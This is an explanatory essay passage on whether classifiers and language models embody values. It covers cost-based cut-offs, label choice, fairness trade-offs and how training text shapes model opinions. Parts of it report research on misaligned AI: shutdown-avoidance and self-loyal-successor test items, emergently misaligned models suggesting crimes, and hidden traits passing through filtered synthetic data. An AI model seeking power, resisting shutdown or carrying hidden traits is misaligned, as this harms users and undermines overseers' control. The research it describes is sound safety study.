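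Greater ability also did not always bring greater goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower when asked, yet did no better than the other models when building was one part of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though they remained well short of what its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

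These results fit Drexler's picture of responsive agency, because the models took up the goal in the prompt and pursued it to some extent. They are less useful for deciding whether a model has a goal of its own, since Everitt and colleagues measured only how well it pursued the assigned one. A low score could mean that the model pursues nothing very strongly, or that training has given it a competing tendency, such as the two they mention, keeping answers short and finishing quickly. The results also don't refute Soares, because the tasks were tiny compared with the projects he had in mind, and he would expect systems that slacken over five blocks to be bad at long projects.

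*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language-model agent coped well when researchers altered its environment without making the task harder, and when the task required intermediate goals. This is what one would expect of a system that pursues a goal through changing conditions. However, the agent also responded to cues that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task. This suggests that its goal is not very firmly fixed and that such cues can compete with it, as one might expect if the model picks up its goals from context.

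The researchers also looked for information about the goal using probes, which are simple models that try to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. This is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' question, since their definition concerns what happens inside a network. But probes alone can't show whether the network has a goal, because a network that predicts the moves in a record of a chess game may well represent that White is trying to win without having that goal itself.

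None of this isolates the effect of prediction. The eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested were finished products, so their scores also reflect everything their developers did after pretraining, including further training. A cleaner experiment would compare a base model with the chat model made from it on the same tasks. This is hard to arrange because a base model treats instructions for building a tower as the start of a document, and may continue with more instructions.

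## What values does a pattern recogniser contain?

The system most favourable to claim B is a classifier, a program that only sorts its inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might take a photograph of a mole and print "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Its builders have to settle several questions that they can't answer from the photographs.

The engineers who build a mole classifier have to choose what it predicts. It could predict whether a mole is cancerous, or whether it is a cancer that would ever make the patient ill, and the two answers may differ for a slow-growing cancer in a 90-year-old. The engineers also choose the categories, including whether borderline moles get their own, and how much each kind of mistake counts during training. Someone has to label the training photographs, and experts sometimes disagree about the same mole. Most classifiers calculate a probability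 before they print a category, so someone must also set the cut-off above which the program prints "suspicious".

The cut-off is the easiest of these to start with, because its connection with values is a matter of arithmetic.

### The cut-off

Let p be the probability that a mole is cancerous. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm, such as a needless biopsy, and C_FN for the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Flagging a mole is a mistake only if the mole is harmless, so it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. Not flagging it costs p × C_FN on average. The general rule, which Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the category with the lowest expected cost. Here that means flagging the mole when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

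p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The program then flags a mole with an 11% chance of being cancerous, although the mole is probably harmless. A cut-off of 0.5 counts the two mistakes as equally bad.

The rule also works in reverse, because anyone who sets a cut-off of t acts as if a miss were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off of 0.2 implies a ratio of four, and 0.8 implies a ratio of one quarter. Many people set a cut-off without thinking about this ratio. They may keep the software's default of 0.5. A clinic may choose a cut-off that flags as many patients as it has available appointments, so its implied ratio depends on how many appointments someone agreed to fund.

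Estimates of the right ratio can differ widely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examines software that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and cites estimates that a miss is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. These ratios imply cut-offs of about 28% and 6%. A defendant with a 15% chance of reoffending is low-risk under the first cut-off and high-risk under the second, and no further facts about the defendant can show which ratio is right.

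Training data can also affect how much a classifier counts each kind of error. Elkan proves a theorem for adjusting the proportion of negative examples in a training set to reflect how bad each kind of error is. Suppose engineers discard eight of every nine photographs of harmless moles. For a type of mole that is cancerous one time in ten, the reduced set has one harmless mole for each cancer instead of nine. A model trained on it will give such a mole a 50% chance of being cancerous instead of 10%, so a cut-off of 0.5 now flags the moles that a cut-off of 0.1 flagged before. Even if the engineers discarded the photographs only to make training easier, keeping the cut-off at 0.5 makes a missed cancer count nine times as much as a false alarm.

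### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science argued about a very similar step in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that scientists make value judgements in the course of science itself, as well as when they choose what to study. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
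3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

People want much more confidence before they accept that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before they accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

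Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this reasoning to dispute its own first step, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. Suppose the batch has a 1% chance of containing active virus. A vet who thinks an infected monkey is 20 times as bad as a wasted batch has a cut-off of about 5% and uses the vaccine. A doctor who thinks an infected child is 10,000 times as bad has a cut-off of 0.01% and throws it away. If a scientist accepted or rejected the hypothesis for both of them, the decision would be wrong for one. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user decide.

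Jeffrey's scientist and Karnofsky's tool both calculate and report, and leave the decision to somebody else. Jeffrey's proposal also gives a simple way to defend claim B. The builders of the mole classifier can delete the cut-off, have the program print "12%", and leave the doctor to weigh a biopsy against a missed cancer.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also needs a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities, or any other hypotheses. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. He also granted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

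The objection has less force against a classifier than against a scientist, because a program can print "12%" without accepting anything. But the people who release the program have to accept that its probabilities are good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's point to a research challenge in predicting people's life outcomes, whose scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may give up a way to make their policies more effective and consistent, but if people wrongly conclude that life outcomes are highly predictable, governments may misallocate money and harm those they meant to help. Deciding how much evidence to demand means weighing the consequences of these two errors.

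Later philosophers found other gaps in Jeffrey's division of labour. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing partly from the form in which they have to report their results. A clinic might likewise want a risk reported as green, amber or red instead of "12%", and somebody then has to decide which probabilities count as amber.

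Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that value judgements enter before anyone has a probability to report, in the choice of methods and the description of evidence. For example, a pathologist with a borderline slide may call it cancerous because a miss would be worse than a false alarm. If many of the mole classifier's training labels come from pathologists who do this, its "12%" is the chance that a cautious pathologist would call the mole cancerous, which is higher than the chance of cancer. A doctor who then applies a low cut-off to avoid misses counts the harm of a miss twice.

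Deleting the cut-off therefore removes one value choice but leaves others. The most important may be which outcome the model estimates the probability of.

### Choosing what to predict

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The hospital they studied automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

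The program's developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, with race left out. Cost was a sensible target because sick people generally need more care, insurers record costs precisely, and the extra care was partly meant to save money. Other developers in the industry also predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

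The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a clinic, lower trust in doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill. The share of patients above the line who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

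To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models the same way except for the outcome each predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
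| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill ones, so a developer who checked only their accuracy could defend any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

The study also tests how well Jeffrey's division of labour works in practice, because doctors helped decide who joined the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. A doctor who receives a score can apply her own view of how bad a mistake would be, but she can't easily turn a prediction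 of spending into a prediction of illness.

### Who supplies the labels

Costs and diagnoses are recorded, but many classifiers predict a judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive, and learn it from examples that people called annotators have labelled for the purpose. Annotators often disagree. According to *Labels have Human Values* (2026), developers have often treated the disagreement as noise and removed it by majority vote or averaging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to genuine differences in interpretation. If so, there may be no single true label to recover.

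*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined how annotators' backgrounds affected their labelling of social media posts about US elections as conspiracy, hate speech, sensationalism, satire or speculation. Political ideology had its largest effect on "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 (0 means no association and 1 means a complete one). Political affiliation had a V of 0.17 for the same label, and education and area of residence mostly had even smaller effects. Affiliation made no notable difference to "satire", although annotators varied more in applying that label than in applying "conspiracy". Politics therefore explains some of the disagreement, mainly about speculation. The choice of categories also matters, because a classifier without a speculation category would have avoided the label that ideology influenced most.

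Even if a developer keeps every vote and trains the classifier to predict the proportion of annotators who would call a comment offensive, the output still depends on whom the developer recruited. Suppose that 70% of one group find a certain joke offensive, but only 20% of another group do. If the first group supplies 80% of the annotators, the proportion is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. If each group supplies half, it is 45%. Both figures are accurate, but a majority vote would make the label "offensive" in the first case and "acceptable" in the second.

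Some researchers now try to preserve the difference. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators who tend to agree and models the groups, while *Labels have Human Values* looks for groups with shared values and makes predictions across them. Such a classifier could report 70% for one group and 20% for the other, which is more informative than a single figure of 60%. But a website still has to leave the joke up or take it down, so somebody must decide whose judgement counts.

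### How training weighs mistakes

Even a classifier that outputs only probabilities needs a training rule for how bad each wrong probability is. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) criticises the usual performance measures for reflecting how often errors occur but not how severe they are, especially when a classifier is confident and wrong.

Two common training objectives penalise confident mistakes very differently. If the model gives a cancerous mole a probability p of being cancerous, the squared error is (1 − p)² and the log loss is −log p. Lowering p from 10% to 1% raises the squared error from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log loss from 2.3 to 4.6. Developers also use log loss to pretrain language models.

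Each objective contains a view about costs, and a short calculation shows what it is. Imagine one user for every cut-off c between 0 and 1. For each of them a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, so that c is the right cut-off by the rule above. A cancerous mole with a score of p slips past every user whose cut-off is higher than p. Their combined loss is

∫ (1 − c) dc, from c = p to c = 1, which equals (1 − p)²/2.

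This is half the squared error, so training on squared error gives every user the same weight. Now give each user a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead. The combined loss becomes

∫ (1/c) dc, from c = p to c = 1, which equals −log p.

This is the log loss, and the calculation for harmless moles works the same way. The weight at a cut-off of 0.01 is about 25 times the weight at 0.5, so log loss puts most weight on people for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

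The choice between the two objectives may matter little in practice. Both are lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and a flexible model with plenty of data can come close to that under either. The results differ when the model can't avoid some errors, because each objective gives priority to reducing different ones.

### When fairness measures conflict

A developer may also want the classifier to treat groups of people equally, and must then decide what to equalise. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, Northpointe's program for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because the defendants who received it were about equally likely to reoffend.

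Chouldechova shows that both findings can be true, and that one leads to the other when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let b be the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend. Precision is the proportion of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the proportion of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag. Then

false alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

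Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both:

- In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 400 of them. At a precision of 0.8, it must also flag 100 people who do not reoffend. That is 100 out of 500, a false alarm rate of 20%.
- In the group with a base rate of 20%, 200 people reoffend and the program flags 160 of them, along with 40 who do not. That is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

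Among people who would not have reoffended, those in the first group are four times as likely as those in the second to get a high-risk rating, although the program has the same precision and miss rate for both groups.

Chouldechova applied the formula to 6,150 defendants whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida. The recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, its false alarm rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. The labelling problem also affects these base rates, because police record more of the crime in places they watch more closely.

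A court could bring the false alarm rates closer together by using a different cut-off for each group. Under the cut-off rule, this would mean treating a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, for one group than for the other. Alternatively, the court could keep a single cut-off and accept a higher false alarm rate for one group. It is mathematically impossible to meet every standard of fairness at once, and mathematics can't settle which of these two options is fairer.

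Reporting only probabilities doesn't avoid the conflict either. Chouldechova cites a result by Kleinberg and colleagues about calibrated scores, meaning that 90% of the people with a score of 90% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. If two groups have different base rates, their average calibrated scores can't match both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. Suppose a program gives only scores of 90% and 10%, and both are calibrated in each group. In a group with a base rate of 50%, half the people get 90%, and those who would not reoffend have an average score of 18%. In a group with a base rate of 20%, one person in eight gets 90%, and the average for those who would not reoffend is 11%.

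### Whether the classifier has a goal

None of this shows that a classifier has goals. An ordinary classifier doesn't compensate when people change how they use its output. If the clinic raises its referral threshold from 10% to 30%, the program still prints 12% for the same photograph, even though that patient will no longer be referred. The health program placed white patients ahead of equally ill Black patients, but the cost label is enough to explain that result, so there is no need to assume the program was trying to produce it.

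Claim A can therefore hold for a classifier when claim B does not, even if the builders never discuss values and leave every setting at its default. Correcting a mistake in a classifier is much easier than in an agent that resisted the change. The manufacturer of the health program repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested replacing the cost label with one that combined cost and health, while keeping the same inputs and training process. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

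## What values does a model take from its training text?

The developers of the health program could correct it by replacing one label, the cost of care. A language model in pretraining has no single label to replace, because the next word is the label at every position in every document. Whoever chooses the documents chooses all these labels at once, and nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of them.

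### Choosing the text

Developers usually assemble the text in four steps:

1. They collect documents, mostly by copying public web pages.
2. They filter the collection, removing duplicates and pages that a program rates as poor or offensive.
3. They decide how much weight each source gets, for example by repeating some sources or saving them for the end of training.
4. Many also add synthetic text, which other models write for the purpose.

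Every step after the first needs a standard. A filter for offensive pages, for instance, needs a definition of "offensive", and annotators disagree about that label. The weight given to each collection of text also matters. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used 90% of its pretraining computation on a broad collection of about 4 terabytes and the other 10% on a more heavily filtered collection of only 180 gigabytes. A page in the smaller collection therefore had more influence than a page in the larger one.

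### Why prediction copies opinions as well as facts

The prediction loss does not distinguish facts from opinions. Suppose a journalist writes that a strike began on a Tuesday and was a disgrace. Training raises the probability of "Tuesday" and "disgrace" in the same way. If another journalist calls the strike courageous, a good predictor has to learn which kind of writer uses which word.

An idealised formula shows how the choice of text affects the result. If the training text comes from several sources, the predictions with the lowest average loss are

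p(word | context) = Σ_s P(s | context) × p_s(word | context).

Here s runs over the sources, and p_s is how often each word follows that context in source s. P(s | context) is the probability that the context came from source s. It is proportional to the source's share of the training text times how common the context is in that source.

A model might be trained on two newspapers that discuss equally often whether to ban cars from a city centre. Writers in the first paper answer yes 80% of the time, and writers in the second 30%. If the first paper supplies 60% of the text and the second 40%, the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. This probability depends on each paper's share of the text, just as the offensiveness score of a joke depends on the mix of annotators.

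The prompt also affects the answer. If the question contains a phrase that is nine times as common in the first paper, the probability that the first paper is the source rises to 93%, and the probability of "yes" rises to 77%. The mix of sources therefore determines a default answer, which applies when the prompt gives no clue about the writer and can be overridden when it does.

### Surveys of default answers

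Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early large-scale attempt to measure these defaults in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's American opinion polls. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of the US public, and of 60 groups within it, that chose that answer.

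Their measure of agreement takes account of how far apart two answers are. For a question with N answers in order, it is

1 − W/(N − 1),

averaged over the questions, where W is the average number of places one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to match the people's. Suppose everyone polled answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next answer, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

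Even the least typical of the 60 groups matched the public better than any of the nine models did. Base models came closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models that were further trained on human feedback came closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid.

This shift is easy to overstate. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal people. The later text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, scored 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.71 with very liberal people. It moved away from both groups, largely because it put nearly all its probability on one answer where real groups are divided. For example, it gave more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden.

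These models are long out of date, but *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found the contrast again when it compared three base models with their further-trained versions on Pew questions about economics. The base models were consistently better at imitating the people surveyed, while the further-trained versions were generally better at directly estimating what share of people would give each answer.

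Surveys of this kind can't show where the opinions came from, so Ceron and colleagues examined the training text. They sampled documents from the training collections of three open models and used other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents were left- or right-leaning, but among these there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the smaller collections used for later training of Olmo 3, there were between 4.5 and 6.3.

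They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement came in 72 combinations of wording and instructions, and each model answered every combination 30 times. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with the stances in their own training text. The base models already showed this pattern, except for Pythia, whose many invalid answers left its correlation statistically insignificant.

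Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation over eight issues is weak evidence of a cause. The stances in the different pretraining collections also had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own. This similarity suggests that developers' filtering choices so far have changed the strength of some stances but not their direction. Testing whether the text causes the opinions requires changing the text and training again.

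### Pretraining on different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this for one subject, the behaviour of AI systems. Training text contains a great deal about AI turning on people, from science fiction to research on AI risk. A model trained to continue text about "an AI assistant" might learn to predict bad behaviour from such a character, and then produce it when a developer gives it that role.

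The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. They trained each on about 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The first version used the text as it was. For the second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI and most negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The third and fourth used the unfiltered text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and other documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. These synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI chose badly in the third version's documents and well in the fourth's.

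The test had 4,174 questions, each with an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one that would help an AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, and had made none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

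| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents in which AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents in which AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest result. Each article question had inspired about 2,800 documents on similar situations, so the 9% might mostly reflect memory of those documents. But no documents were written for the textbook questions, so such memory can't explain the drop to 6% on them.

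The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, because the researchers presented the answers in both orders. The first and third versions scored close to that on the article questions, so they may have had little preference between the actions. The added bad examples also made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced it with repeats of other documents. The second version therefore differs from the first in more than its exposure to text about AI.

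Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the version with good examples. The version with added bad examples ended up better than the one with ordinary text, so more bad text doesn't always lead to a worse finished model. This is possibly because a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, making it easier for later training to suppress.

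Developers may not need to retrain a model from scratch to use this effect. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points. These results come from a single training run for each version, on models far smaller than the leading ones.

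### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Each of those pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Fine-tuning a finished model on a small set of examples takes much less computing, and it has produced some stranger results.

The best-known experiment on how training text shapes a model's values comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

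In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause some misalignment, while for code it took 75%.

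Other groups have found the same effect in other companies' models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports produced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to characters that the model had learned from its pretraining text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The most influential one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they artificially increased its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they decreased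 it in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell.

In the formula for mixed sources, fine-tuning of this kind works like changing the weight given to each source. The model's original training text comes from many sorts of writer, and some, such as villains and satirists, are much more likely than others to give terrible advice about brakes. Training on such advice increases the weight given to those writers, which also makes everything else they would say more likely.

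In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil character. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far its activity on 822 other prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the average got the most evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. They argue that distance shouldn't matter if fine-tuning simply switched the model's character. In models that they only instructed to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08.

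The four instructed models varied widely around that average, from −0.66 to +0.69. But Li and colleagues have other evidence that the effect depends on the details of the data. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misaligned answers fell by about half on average. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment spreads more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. For example, a model trained to tutor people badly in medicine is likely to tutor them badly in finance too.

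Fine-tuning on bad answers doesn't seem to install one evil character that behaves the same way everywhere. Earlier training still appears to matter, since Li and colleagues predicted the spread from the model's state before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could also partly predict a fine-tuned model's answers from its earlier internal activity. However, when Tice and colleagues tested pretraining on their documents about well-behaved AI, it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

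### Traits that pass through number sequences

Filtering works only if the filter can recognise what it should remove. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case where it can't. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
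2. They asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes named the teacher's animal, although it had seen only numbers. The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher produces. Learning to match those digits can also make the student more likely to name the animal.

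Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and also when the teacher's trait was misalignment. If the effect were general, it would matter for the synthetic text in pretraining, because a developer could read all of that text and find nothing wrong.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is much more fragile. Most such experiments on open models use a shortcut called LoRA, which leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of this addition. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's numbers in the ordinary way. It also depended on the prompt. Students trained with an opening line that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 98% of their answers when tested with the same line, but in about 1% when the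 line called them Qwen.

Askin and colleagues, however, found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes its own training answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for the words the student chose. The transfer was stronger than when the student was fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. But they also used LoRA, so their result doesn't answer the main criticism. Nief and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes its models, where the effect has been most consistent, and they tested harmless preferences, not misalignment. Researchers don't yet know whether synthetic text can carry hidden traits into a model during pretraining.

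### Would training only on true statements help?

If training copies opinions, developers could try to remove them by training only on true statements. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that often attract false answers, and simple facts written by other models.

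These models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap was usually wider in larger models and varied by topic. Left-leaning statements did best on labour unions, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

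Political content in the data can't easily explain this, because there was very little of it and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether style could explain it. False statements and right-leaning statements might both contain more negative words, for instance, and a model could learn to give these lower scores. The researchers trained a very simple model that looks only at short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by other models but no clear pattern on the other three sets.

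Fulay and colleagues also raise the possibility that the lean comes from pretraining. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection in which Ceron and colleagues later counted about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If accurate statements often appeared alongside left-leaning opinions there, training the model to reward accurate statements might also raise its scores for those opinions. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how a model trained only on true statements from the beginning would turn out.

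Even a model trained only on true statements would take on values from which truths its training text includes. One accurate report on a new bypass might cover shorter journeys, and another might cover the houses that the builders will demolish. A model that reads a thousand reports of the first kind for every one of the second will usually mention journey times when someone asks about a bypass. It will also learn opinions from true sentences about them, such as "most residents oppose the bypass". Yudkowsky's use of Hume implies that the facts alone don't determine how to weigh ten minutes of driving against a family's home.

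Training on accurate text can also change how a model behaves. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They fine-tuned it briefly on correct health advice, and nearly all of the misalignment disappeared. Besides being accurate, the advice was an example of someone trying to help.

### Many viewpoints in one model

The main objection to all these measurements is that a model of text represents many viewpoints without holding any. It can continue a socialist's speech or a libertarian's, so a survey measures the prompt more than the model. Santurkar and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that they don't regard language models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who helped to make them.

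There is good evidence for the objection. When Santurkar and colleagues told their models to answer as a member of a certain group, most of them moved closer to that group's real answers. The models were also inconsistent across topics, and even the generally liberal ones gave conservative answers about religion. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of questions for their fine-tuned models, the average evilness of the answers varied by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the tokens.

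But a model can have a default even if a prompt can change it. Tice and colleagues asked all four of their models the same questions in the same eight formats and varied only the training text, so the prompts can't explain why one model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and another 9%. Ceron and colleagues averaged over 72 versions of each statement and still found a clear stance on most issues. Anyone who asks a question without giving the model a character to play gets the default answer, and the people who chose the training text have influenced that answer, whether or not they meant to. This is a problem for Claim B even if the objection is correct.

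Prompts are also less effective than the objection implies, at least in chat models. In Santurkar and colleagues' experiment, instructions to answer as a certain group helped only modestly, and the models still imitated some groups better than others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly gave chat models the same imaginary person and the same survey question. On more than half of the questions the answer was identical every time, although real people who fit the same description would disagree. This lack of variation was worse than in the base models and grew with each stage of further training. Yet the error fell by more than half when the researchers asked the models to describe how the answers would be distributed, so the models had information about many viewpoints even though they usually expressed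 only one.

None of this settles whether a model holds values the way a person does. Someone who values honesty will usually act on it in situations nobody has described to them, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and won't give it up after a short course of unrelated lessons. Wang and colleagues removed most of the misalignment from their model with about 35 small steps of training on secure code, which suggests that the model had no tendency to preserve it. The good behaviour in Tice and colleagues' model lasted better, but the further training it survived was fairly light and didn't oppose it.

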